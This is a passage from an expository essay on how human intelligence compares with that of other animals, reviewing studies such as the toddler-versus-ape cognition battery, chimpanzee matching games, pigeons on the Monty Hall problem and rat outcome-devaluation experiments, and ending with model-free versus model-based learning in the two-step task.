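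The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a question about biology this way. Under the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends more on the biological evidence.

Octopuses, crows and elephants each became clever separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory and tool use. Evolution can apparently produce that much intelligence without extraordinary luck, unless the luck lay in some feature of the shared ancestor. No other lineage has reached the human level, but humans may have prevented others from doing so by occupying the niche first.

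Shulman and Bostrom discuss "hard steps", developments so improbable that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If several happened on a planet anyway, they should be spread out over its history. This model implies that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

If a single lucky change, such as the capacity for language, produced most of the human advantage, it could have carried our ancestors well past the minimum, which would undermine the threshold argument. The model allows for such a jump but doesn't show that one happened.

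Others think humans are near a ceiling. Miles (2024) argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that clever animals cheat each other too well to live in large groups. In his account, humans escaped that limit when their brains became complex enough for shared concepts to bond strangers. From then on, bonds between people were cultural and natural selection had nothing to act on, so he concludes that no species anywhere can evolve to be cleverer than we are.

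Even if selection for intelligence did stop once culture began, the species would be left at about the level culture requires, which is close to what Bostrom says. That would limit what natural selection produces without limiting what minds are possible. But selection may not have stopped. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich believes that the need to store cultural knowledge drove the expansion of the human brain. If so, culture made selection for intelligence stronger.

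A ceiling set by the biological drawbacks of intelligence is more plausible. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its resting energy, and Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence can also mean slower maturation. These drawbacks might have stopped our ancestors from becoming more intelligent, but they would not apply to every possible mind. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?*, which its author describes as free speculation, raises the possibility that the brain's methods are already close to the best any computer could use. The author accepts that the same methods would achieve more with greater speed and memory.

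### Stranded explorers

Much of this assumes that civilisation measures individual brainpower. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, credits human dominance to "the unique ingenuity of our brains". In an interview with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, Henrich instead attributes human success to our ability to learn from others, "not to our raw brainpower". That learning produces cumulative culture, knowledge that grows over generations because people copy and improve what others have found.

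One test of this is how people manage without the relevant culture. In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across the interior of Australia. As the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* recounts, they ran out of food on the way back and became stranded at Cooper's Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people seemed to thrive. Henrich (2016), in the public lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, notes that the explorers could not fish or hunt there. They lived for a time on fish from the Yandruwandha and on nardoo, a local plant that the Yandruwandha knew how to make safe, before Burke and Wills died. Sir John Franklin and 128 officers and crew died on his Arctic expedition of the 1840s. An essay from the Leakey Foundation argues that nobody in that position could invent a kayak and work out what the Inuit know about seals, let alone everything else needed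 to survive there.

Other factors complicate these cases. The BBC also blames poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune for the Australian disaster, and anyone collecting stories of lost explorers will mostly find disasters. The men also had a culture, though it was of little use where they were. Still, they had strong reasons to solve the problem and plenty of time to try, and they failed at things local people did every day.

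Reasoning can even make matters worse. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* cites Henrich's point that long soaking and toasting can make it edible, but that amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped some of the soaking would save work and notice nothing wrong, but would do more harm than a cook who followed the tradition without understanding it.

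### The Tasmanian tools

If culture depends on many people learning from each other, a small population might lose what it knows. Henrich used this idea to explain an apparent loss of complex tools in Tasmania after its isolation from mainland Australia. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few happen to be better, and a larger population produces more of these improvements.

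*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) describes the model's assumptions. If copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the average change in the best skill from one generation to the next is

−α + β × (0.58 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. With α = 5 and β = 1, fifty learners lose about half a unit of skill per generation, while two hundred gain about 0.9. The break-even point is about 83 people.

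Critics have challenged both the model and the history. Bentley and O'Brien suggested that the result may depend on the shape of the curve and on the assumption that learners can identify the most skilled person to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population mattered much less under a different definition of complexity. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites a review of the archaeology that disputes the loss itself. Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools, but they made stone tools, clothes and canoes, which are more complex.

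The same study asked people to make paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. Flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw one, possibly because several designs overloaded their memory. But seeing four designs is very different from living in a large population, and evidence from real societies gives some support to the idea that larger populations have more complex technology. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) compared 40 small-scale groups and found that population size accounted for 39% of the variation in the complexity of their toolkits. Tasmania is weak evidence for Henrich's theory that people depend on inherited knowledge, but the theory can be true whether or not small populations tend to lose that knowledge.

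### Individuals or groups

Henrich's evidence should lower any estimate of individual intelligence based on what civilisation has achieved. No one person worked out how to build a rocket from nothing, so rockets are weak evidence of how clever one person is. Henrich's evidence does not lower estimates that come from testing people individually, such as the experiments that give toddlers and apes the same problems.

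Individual reasoning is still important. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple computer programs produce virtual tools. Human reasoning played an important part in the innovations, but groups made more complex tools than any isolated person could in the same time. Learning from others is also a mental ability, because the learner has to work out whom to copy and what that person is trying to do.

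Some of the intelligence seems to belong to the group. The manioc recipe solves a problem that perhaps none of its users understand, much as the desert ant's navigation solves a problem the ant doesn't understand. But a society must have goals to be intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense, and a tradition can persist without serving any goal its members share. It seems safer to say that groups accumulate solutions, and that individuals are intelligent enough to pass them on and occasionally add to them.

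Bostrom's minimum may therefore be a minimum of copying ability rather than of individual problem-solving ability. A species might start a civilisation once its members could copy each other well enough for knowledge to build up, even if they were mediocre at solving new problems alone. A reply to *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that Bostrom's point still holds, because humans probably have a primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, or they would have started a civilisation sooner. This argument has the same weakness as before, since knowledge could have taken a very long time to accumulate even among excellent copiers.

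### Intelligence and survival

Some sceptics ask whether human intelligence is good for us. In *What's so great about human intelligence?*, Gregg (2022) sets out themes from his book *If Nietzsche Were a Narwhal*. He reports that crows become nervous when a stick pokes out of a hole in a wall, unless they have seen a person go behind the wall who could be moving the stick. Humans have taken this kind of causal reasoning much further and used it to develop both medicine and weapons of mass destruction. A dog that hides from thunder does just as well without knowing what causes the thunder.

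Klotz argues from the fossil record. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, able to eat many kinds of food, and able to burrow or live in water. Among mammals today, species with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, partly because they breed slowly. Larger-brained birds, however, have lower death rates in the wild. Klotz adds that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that leads a species to endanger itself, through inventions such as nuclear weapons.

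The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it matches a whole group of related species against one species, humans. The human lineage is as old as the crabs' if we count our ancestors in the same way. The mass extinctions are weak evidence too, since no animal alive at the time could have seen an asteroid coming or done anything about it. Klotz accepts that a more advanced intelligence might have fared differently, but calls this speculative.

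His point about self-inflicted danger is stronger, but it concerns the value of intelligence, not how much of it humans have. A very intelligent species could still be short-lived, and bacteria have lasted for billions of years without being intelligent. Causing our own extinction would count against human intelligence only if people wanted to avoid it and could have. Even then, individual reasoning might not be at fault, because two governments can each choose sensibly by their own standards and still end up in a war neither wanted.

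## Experiments that compare humans with other animals

If human success depends mainly on learning from others, as Henrich argues, young children should be much better than apes at learning from people, but not necessarily better at anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

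### Toddlers and apes

The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old. Each child or ape worked alone with a human experimenter for three to five hours, spread over several days.

Ten of the tasks were physical and concerned space, quantities and causes. In one, the experimenter hid a reward under a cup and then moved the cups around. The six social tasks concerned learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else was looking at or trying to do.

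Children and chimpanzees were both correct on about 68% of the physical trials, and orangutans on 59%. On the social trials the children were correct 74% of the time, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. These averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a reward while cups change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a rattle to work out where food is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
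| Reaching food with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's cue to hidden food | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Showing a person where food is hidden | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what a person is trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Guessing would score 50% on some tasks, 33% on others and 0% on the rest, so the figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

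Herrmann and colleagues tested two explanations of the human advantage. If a larger brain simply made people better at everything, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task, but they were ahead mainly on the social ones. The researchers therefore favour what they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that children develop special skills for learning from other people early in life and use these skills to build most of their other distinctive abilities.

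The toddlers tied on physical tasks with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. This result suggests where the human advantage begins, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is in adults, who would presumably find all 16 tasks easy.

The size of the social gap also depends heavily on one task, copying a demonstration. The social score is the average of three scales, and this task makes up one of them by itself, with only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

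The division into social and physical tasks is also open to doubt. The children beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may be a general grasp of hidden causes, of which other people's thoughts are one kind. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later reanalysis of the children's and chimpanzees' scores did not support the division and instead found a separate group of spatial abilities.

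### Whether the tests were fair

The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that human experimenters put apes at a disadvantage, because only the children were tested by a member of their own species. This would matter most on the social tasks, which depend on reading the experimenter's face and hands, and those are the tasks the apes did badly on.

Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated the problem. Earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant difference in how animals performed with human partners and with partners of their own species. The apes had also grown up in close contact with people, and in a separate test they approached unfamiliar people and objects more readily than the children did. Boldness in that test was unrelated to their social scores.

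The boldness test addresses the concern that the apes were uneasy, but not the concern that human signals are harder for apes to read, since a relaxed ape could still misunderstand a glance. The earlier studies are better evidence on that second concern. But the experimenter's species does affect some results in other animals. Pika and colleagues cite a study in which young ravens followed the gaze of other ravens at about eight weeks old, but did not follow a human's gaze until seven weeks later.

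Pika and colleagues adapted the battery for eight ravens, which chose cups by pecking or pointing with their beaks, and tested them at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age. The ravens performed as well at four months as at sixteen, and their results were close to those of adult apes on everything except the spatial tasks. The sample was small, and one bird stopped taking part during the second round. The evidence that the gap between ravens and apes varied with the type of task was borderline (p = 0.059), although Pika and colleagues call it significant. The general similarity is still striking, given that the ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago.

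Monkeys did well too. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five baboons. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on the spatial tasks, and better than both monkey species on the tasks about causes, mainly because no monkey managed to use a stick as a tool. On the tasks meant to test understanding of other minds, the macaques did better than both chimpanzees and orangutans. Schmitt and colleagues do not conclude that macaques understand minds better. One of those tasks requires the animal to look where a person is looking, which could be little more than a reflex.

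Apes have considerably larger brains than these monkeys, so perhaps the extra brain adds little, or perhaps the battery is poor at detecting differences in ability. Schmitt and colleagues point out that many of the tasks come from research on child development and target specifically human skills, so they may be too hard for both apes and monkeys, which would hide a difference between them. If the battery is insensitive, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weaker evidence that the two are equally able. But the battery did detect a difference between chimpanzees and orangutans on those tasks, so it isn't completely insensitive.

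Four species of parrot mostly performed at chance on a similar battery, despite performing impressively in other experiments. Pika and colleagues suggest that upbringing may explain some of the parrots' poor results. Two people who had raised the ravens by hand also tested them, while the people who tested the parrots had not raised them. Even the ravens may have treated the experimenter as a rival for the food.

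The psychologist Euan Macphail took this kind of reasoning much further. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) describes his view that all vertebrates probably have comparable intellectual abilities once we correct for differences in their senses, movements and incentives. Zentall tested this idea on pigeons in several ways, and reports that the birds either showed the ability being tested or had biases similar to people's. Macphail's idea is a useful warning against assuming that an animal that fails a test lacks the ability. However, it is very hard to refute, because a believer can blame any failure on the test.

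### Competitive games

Competition may suit chimpanzees better than cooperation with a human. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees play against each other on touch screens. On each turn, each chimpanzee pressed Left or Right. One won food if their choices matched, and the other won food if they differed.

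Neither player should be predictable in a game like this. Game theory predicts how often each player will press each button at a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

Suppose that a match on Left earns the Matcher three pieces of food, a match on Right earns one, and any mismatch earns the Mismatcher two. Let q be the probability that the Mismatcher presses Right. The Matcher can then expect 3 × (1 − q) pieces from pressing Left and q pieces from pressing Right. If one of these were larger, the Matcher would always press that button, and the Mismatcher could win every time by pressing the other. At equilibrium they must therefore be equal:

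3 × (1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4

The Mismatcher should press Right 75% of the time. The Mismatcher wins two pieces either way, so by the same reasoning the Matcher should press each button half the time. Strangely, the Mismatcher should favour one button even though only the Matcher's prizes are unequal.

The chimpanzees' choices were very close to the predicted ones. The theory predicted that Mismatchers would press Right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time in three versions of the game, and the chimpanzees in that role averaged 50%, 73% and 79%. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played only the third version. Their choices differed from the predicted proportions by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 for the chimpanzees.

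Martin and colleagues admit that the conditions differed between the species. Each chimpanzee pair was a mother and her child, while the people were strangers. The chimpanzees played for food, and they played many more rounds. The people in Bossou had a strong financial incentive, while those in Japan had none. The people also could not talk, so they could not use an important human ability.

Martin and colleagues doubt that these differences explain the result. Kinship should have made the chimpanzees less competitive, the two human groups played similarly despite their different incentives, and the chimpanzees were still closer to equilibrium when the comparison used only their first 400 rounds. The humans' errors were also about as large as is typical in other experiments. Martin and colleagues instead attribute the result to chimpanzees responding more strongly than humans do to an opponent's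 recent choices. The evidence for that is weaker, because the analysis left out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which the animals strongly favoured one side of the screen.

Even if the difference is real, playing close to equilibrium isn't the same as playing well. In the example above, suppose the Mismatcher presses Right only 60% of the time. The Matcher can now expect 1.2 pieces of food from Left and 0.6 from Right, so it should press Left every time. That is as far as possible from its equilibrium of 50%, but it is the best response to this opponent. Two players can also approach equilibrium without understanding the game, if each favours whichever choice has recently earned it more food. The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees learn quickly from a rival's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they reason about strategy better than people do.

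### Ayumu's memory

Tetsuro Matsuzawa, one of the researchers on that study, has proposed that human ancestors lost some of their memory skills as their brains made room for language. His best-known evidence comes from a chimpanzee called Ayumu. In one task, nine numerals appear scattered on a screen. When Ayumu touches the lowest, white squares cover the other eight, and he has to touch those in ascending order from memory. At five and a half years old, he got more than 80% of these trials right and took an average of only 0.67 seconds to make the first touch.

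Martin and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no human had been shown to match the chimpanzee's speed and accuracy on this task. On an easier version, in which five numerals appear for 0.21 seconds before squares cover them, people reached similar scores after training, so practice accounts for at least some of his advantage. Comparing a chimpanzee who has spent years on number tasks with a person who is new to them puts the person at a disadvantage, just as using human experimenters may put apes at a disadvantage.

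One exceptional animal is also weak evidence for a trade-off between language and memory. Even if chimpanzees generally remembered briefly seen positions better than humans do, language would be only one of many possible explanations.

Ayumu and five other chimpanzees later learned to put numerals from 1 to 19 in order. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) report that one of them, Pal, mastered the two-digit numerals with 100% accuracy. The study lasted three years and eight months, and all six chimpanzees already knew the order from 1 to 9 when it began. The six people tested for comparison needed no special training, but they had used numerals all their lives. They did only the version without a memory test, so the study did not compare the two species' memory.

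### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem is a puzzle in which a game show contestant chooses one of three closed doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Most people stay with their first choice, but switching doubles the chance of winning. The first choice is right one time in three, and switching then loses. The other two times, the host has removed the only other losing door, so switching wins.

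Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, adapted the Monty Hall problem for pigeons. A bird pecked one of three lit keys. One second later, that key and one other lit up again, and the bird earned grain if it then pecked the correct key. The six pigeons switched keys on 36% of trials on the first day and on 96% by the thirtieth.

Six students played a similar game for points and did much worse. They switched on 57% of the first 50 trials and 66% of the last 50, out of 200. Since switching won two-thirds of the time, this looks like probability matching, the tendency to choose each option about as often as it pays off. Matching seems reasonable, but it costs points. Someone who switches on two-thirds of trials and stays on the rest can expect to win

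(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9

of the time, or about 111 trials in 200. Someone who always switches can expect to win about 133.

Herbranson and Schroeder also reversed the game, so that staying won two-thirds of the time. Six different pigeons soon learned to stay on almost every trial, while another six students still switched on 28% of the last 50 trials. This shows that the students' problem was not simply a reluctance to switch, and that the pigeons were learning from rewards and had not worked out the logic of the original puzzle. A commenter in the forum thread *pigeons outperform humans at the monty hall dilemma* objects that the experiment may have little to do with the puzzle, since the students never learned how the computer placed the prizes.

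The human results are weak evidence. The pigeons had up to 100 trials a day for 30 days, while the students had only 200 trials in total, although they improved very little after the first 50. Six people are also too few for a reliable average. The 95% confidence interval for how often they switched at the end ran from 45% to 86%, which includes the 50% expected from random choice. An average of two-thirds doesn't show that any individual was matching, because four people who always switched and two who never did would produce the same figure.

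Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012) repeated the comparison in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*. The students began to switch on most trials much sooner than the pigeons did. Some students, pigeons and preschool children came close to switching every time, but most did not. When switching won 90% of the time, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch on nearly every trial. Mazur and Kahlbaugh conclude that much of the difficulty is in noticing the difference between the two probabilities of winning. In another laboratory, pigeons did only slightly better than people. In a comparison of people and rhesus monkeys, only about half the participants of each species learned to make the better choice.

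Other animals also show probability matching. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes an experiment in which a grey parrot called Griffin had to name an object that a researcher had drawn from a bucket containing three of one kind for every one of another. At first he strongly favoured the common kind, which was the best strategy, but he moved towards naming each kind about as often as it came up. This result comes from one bird, but other researchers have found matching in many species.

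Matching can also be reasonable, because a person who suspects that a sequence has a hidden pattern has to try both options to find it. If there is no pattern, the person earns fewer points by searching, but a student in a psychology experiment cannot know that at the start.

People do badly on the written Monty Hall puzzle. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer with an explanation. According to Herbranson and Schroeder, she received 10,000 letters, 92% of which disagreed with her. The mathematician Paul Erdős refused to accept the answer until he saw a computer simulation. Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018), in *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, reviewed almost two decades of research and found reasons why people go wrong at every stage of the problem.

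Practice doesn't necessarily correct this mistake. In one experiment, people, capuchins and rhesus monkeys all quickly learned to switch in a computer version of the game. But when the people then read the classic puzzle, they went back to keeping their first choice. They had learned that switching won more often without learning why, which counts against treating human success at a task as proof of reasoning. Pigeons can't attempt the written puzzle, so these failures can't show that pigeons reason better than people.

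### Sunk costs and changes of mind

Another well-known human error is to let past spending affect a choice about the future. For example, someone might sit through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive. The money is gone whether they stay or leave, so they should consider only whether the rest of the evening would be better spent elsewhere. Economists call money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered a sunk cost.

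In *The Sunk Cost and Concorde Effects*, Arkes and Ayton (1999) asked whether people are less rational than other animals when it comes to the sunk cost error, which is continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. They found no convincing case of an animal making this error, and suggested that human adults make it because they apply a sensible rule against waste where it doesn't belong. If they were right, the human ability to learn general rules makes people behave less rationally in these situations than animals that lack it.

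Later experiments suggest that other animals, like people, are less willing to give something up once they have put time or work into it. In *Sensitivity to "Sunk Costs" in Mice, Rats, and Humans* (Sweis and colleagues, 2018), mice and rats waited for food and people waited for short videos. In all three species, those who had already waited longer were less likely to give up, even when the time left to wait was the same. Similarly, pigeons that have started working for food on one schedule often carry on with it when they could switch to a better one.

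The same behaviour may have different causes in mice and people, and a rule against waste may make the human version worse. But the error itself is not evidence that humans are unusually irrational, and it seems unlikely to depend on imagination, which Nanay blames for human irrationality.

Animals can also do things that people tend to think only humans can do. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published in *Science* in 2025, Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees a clue about where a reward was, then a second clue that pointed somewhere else. The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the second clue was weaker than the first and to change it when the second clue was stronger.

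The chimpanzees weren't simply following the latest clue, because then they would have changed their minds every time. But they could have been following whichever clue made the bigger impression, which could explain the basic pattern. Schleihauf and colleagues ran further experiments, and argue that the chimpanzees were weighing the evidence itself. Even if they are right, an animal that can weigh evidence about food may still fail to act on what it knows. Chimpanzees often fail in this way when they have to point to the smaller of two piles of sweets to get the larger one.

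The result bears on the claim about drives because the same action can involve both a drive and reasoning. A hungry chimpanzee, for example, may reason quite well about where the food is. The result is also a reason to be careful with the idea that human reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top of an animal mind, because some of what that animal mind does may be reasoning too.

### What a win on one task is worth

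An animal can beat people at a task without being more intelligent than they are. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes pigeons that learned to sort images of tissue into benign and malignant, and became as accurate as experienced human pathologists, even with images they had never seen before. But a pathologist also knows what cancer is and what the result means for the patient, and can learn a different job. The pigeon's skill is closer to what Cosmides and Tooby call dedicated intelligence, which here happens to be useful for a task that pigeons never faced in the wild.

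Ayumu's memory and the chimpanzees' competitive play are also successes in very few environments, like Deep Blue's chess. Nothing in these experiments suggests that any animal does better than people across a wide range of environments.

In these experiments, the human lead over other animals is very large where language or learning from others helps, but small or absent in some tests of quick learning, spatial memory and repeated choice. If pigeons do better than humans on one test, that does not show that humans are not very intelligent.

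Such comparisons rank species but cannot place humans on an absolute scale. Even the rankings have a weakness, because people choose the tasks, whoever runs the experiment. Ravens hide food in many places and have to remember where they put it while rivals try to steal it. Tests designed around what ravens need to do would probably include many tasks of this kind, and the average person might not do very well on them.

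## Experiments that separate reactive from goal-directed behaviour

A good score on a task does not show what produced it. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to eat, or the lever may simply trigger the press, and the behaviour would look the same either way. To tell these explanations apart, psychologists change either what the food is worth to the rat or what pressing the lever does, and see whether the rat keeps pressing.

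### Spoiling the food

Changing what the food is worth is called outcome devaluation. The classic experiment is by Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it worked:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
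2. Some of the rats then ate the pellets and had an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds of this they ate fewer pellets. The other rats also had pellets and injections, but at separate times, so they did not connect the two.
3. Both groups went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

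The lever must deliver no pellets in the last step. If it did, the rats could learn that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and even a purely automatic response would weaken. Without pellets, the rats could press less only by combining two things they already knew, that pressing brought pellets and that pellets had become unpleasant. Their pressing therefore counts as goal-directed action.

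The rats pressed only because they were hungry, so their behaviour still depended on a drive. Passing the test is therefore evidence against the claim that a rat only reacts, but not against the claim that drives set its goals.

Rats may also need to taste a food to learn that they no longer want it. In several experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, rats that became ill once after drinking sucrose did not press the lever less until they had tasted the sucrose again. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports a similar result with hunger. Rats that had learned to press for pellets while hungry pressed less when better fed only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state.

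Other researchers found that rats could adjust without a second taste, and Balleine and colleagues suggest that whether rats need one depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, for sucrose. Eight rats became ill straight after the session and the other eight six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sucrose. The next day, the first eight did less of the second action than the other rats, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action nearest the reward is partly a Pavlovian response, an inborn reaction to a cue for something good or bad, while the earlier action depends on what the rat has learned about the reward's value.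 If so, two kinds of control can operate within a single sequence lasting a few seconds.

Extensive training changes the result, according to the animal research summarised in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). Rats press less for food they no longer want after moderate practice, but keep pressing for it after extensive practice, which is the standard evidence that an action has become a habit. However, rats that learn with a choice of two actions can stay goal-directed even after extensive training. Habits also form more readily when food becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses. One possible reason is that pressing faster earns little extra food when food depends on time, so the rat has less chance to notice that its behaviour makes a difference.

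### Breaking the link

The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as ever and changes the effect of pressing. The important quantity is

P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

which is how much pressing raises the probability of food. Suppose food arrives 50% of the time when the rat presses and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The difference is 0.4, so pressing is worthwhile. If the experimenter then provides food 50% of the time whatever the rat does, the difference is zero and a goal-directed rat should press less. A habitual one should carry on, especially as food still follows half of its presses.

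The difference can also be negative, so that the action drives the reward away. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, arranged this for hungry chicks a few days old. A device tracked each chick along a straight runway and moved its food cup in the same direction, twice as far as the chick had moved. Walking towards the cup therefore widened the gap by the distance the chick walked, and walking away narrowed it by the same amount. From the nearest starting point, a chick could reach the food by walking 7.6 centimetres away from it.

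Most of them could not do this reliably. Each of the 20 chicks had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. They reached the food on 35% of trials when the cup moved alone, and on 22% when all their visible surroundings moved with it. Another 20 chicks had a cup that moved half as far as they did, so they could catch it by walking towards it for longer. They succeeded on 94% to 99% of trials. When Hershberger switched the device off at the end, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time.

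When the cup moved alone, nearly all the chicks learned at some point to walk to a piece of shiny tape that marked where they would meet it. They then got worse because they began turning towards the cup too early, and once a chick had turned, it chased the cup away. The most successful chick in the harder condition walked sideways with its head up, looking at the wall above the food. It reached the cup on 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup away like the others.

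One explanation is that approaching food is a Pavlovian response, which food triggers whether or not approaching works. Hershberger instead thinks that a chick aims to make the food loom larger, and that its legs automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it wants to see, as a thermostat corrects the temperature. Reversing the effect of movement makes this correction increase the error. On his account the chick does have a goal, but the automatic process that serves it fails. Either way, the chicks did not properly adjust their walking to its consequences. They were very young and came from small cages that were dark most of the time, so the experiment cannot show how well an experienced adult would do.

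### Sweets and numerals

The chimpanzees in *Responses to quantity* (Boysen and Berntson, 1995) had a similar problem and far more experience. One chimpanzee chose between two groups of one to six sweets. The group it chose went to a second chimpanzee, and the chooser got the other. If the groups were six and one, the chooser had to pick the single sweet to get six. Neither animal could do this consistently, and both kept choosing the larger group.

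Boysen and Berntson then replaced the sweets with numerals. The animal making the choice immediately began to pick the smaller numeral, and so received more sweets. Boysen, Berntson and colleagues found the same with five chimpanzees trained to use numbers (*Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, 1996).

The immediate change matters because the chimpanzees should have needed time to learn the rule with numerals if they had not already understood it. They seem to have learned the rule but been unable to follow it with real sweets in front of them. Boysen and Berntson suggest that the sight of food produces a tendency to choose the larger amount, and that using symbols avoids this.

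The strength of this tendency varies from ape to ape. *How the great apes (Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus, Pan paniscus and Gorilla gorilla)* compared chimpanzees, orangutans, bonobos and gorillas on the same kind of task and found large differences between individuals but no systematic differences between species. Some members of each species solved the task. Whether the apes could see the food also affected how well they did.

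### Stored values and worked-out values

Computer science offers a precise way to describe the difference between habits and goal-directed action. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and corrects it after each result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner received and what it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the error the learner corrects in one update. This learner does not represent why an action was rewarded.

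A model-based learner knows what leads to what, and works out the value when it needs it:

value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × value of outcome, summed over the possible outcomes

Devaluation is supposed to distinguish model-based from model-free learners. Suppose a lever produces a pellet 80% of the time and a pellet is worth 1. Both learners come to value pressing at 0.8. Then the pellets become worthless while the learners are away from the lever. The model-based learner multiplies 0.8 by the new value, 0, and stops pressing. The model-free learner still values pressing at 0.8, because it hasn't pressed the lever since the change and so has had no prediction error to correct that value. It keeps pressing until unrewarded presses lower it.

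Model-free learning can be a sensible strategy because it saves the effort of planning and works well in a stable environment, but it adjusts slowly when circumstances change.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) devised a game in which the two learners make different choices. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round they chose one of two symbols, here called A and B, and the choice took them to one of two coloured screens. They then chose one of two options on that screen and either won money or didn't.

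If A led to the pink screen 70% of the time and the blue screen 30% of the time, B did the reverse. These probabilities stayed fixed, but the chance of winning with each of the four options on the screens drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

The revealing case is a win after a rare transition. Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and α is 0.5. The player chooses A, unusually lands on blue, picks an option and wins. Both learners raise the value of that blue option:

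0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

They differ on the first choice. In its simplest form, the model-free learner applies the same correction to A, raising it to 0.75 as well, and leaves B at 0.5. It will tend to choose A again because A came before a win.

The model-based learner reasons that blue is now the better screen and that B is the usual way to get there:

- value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
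- value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B, the symbol it didn't choose. After a win that followed a common transition, both learners would favour repeating A.

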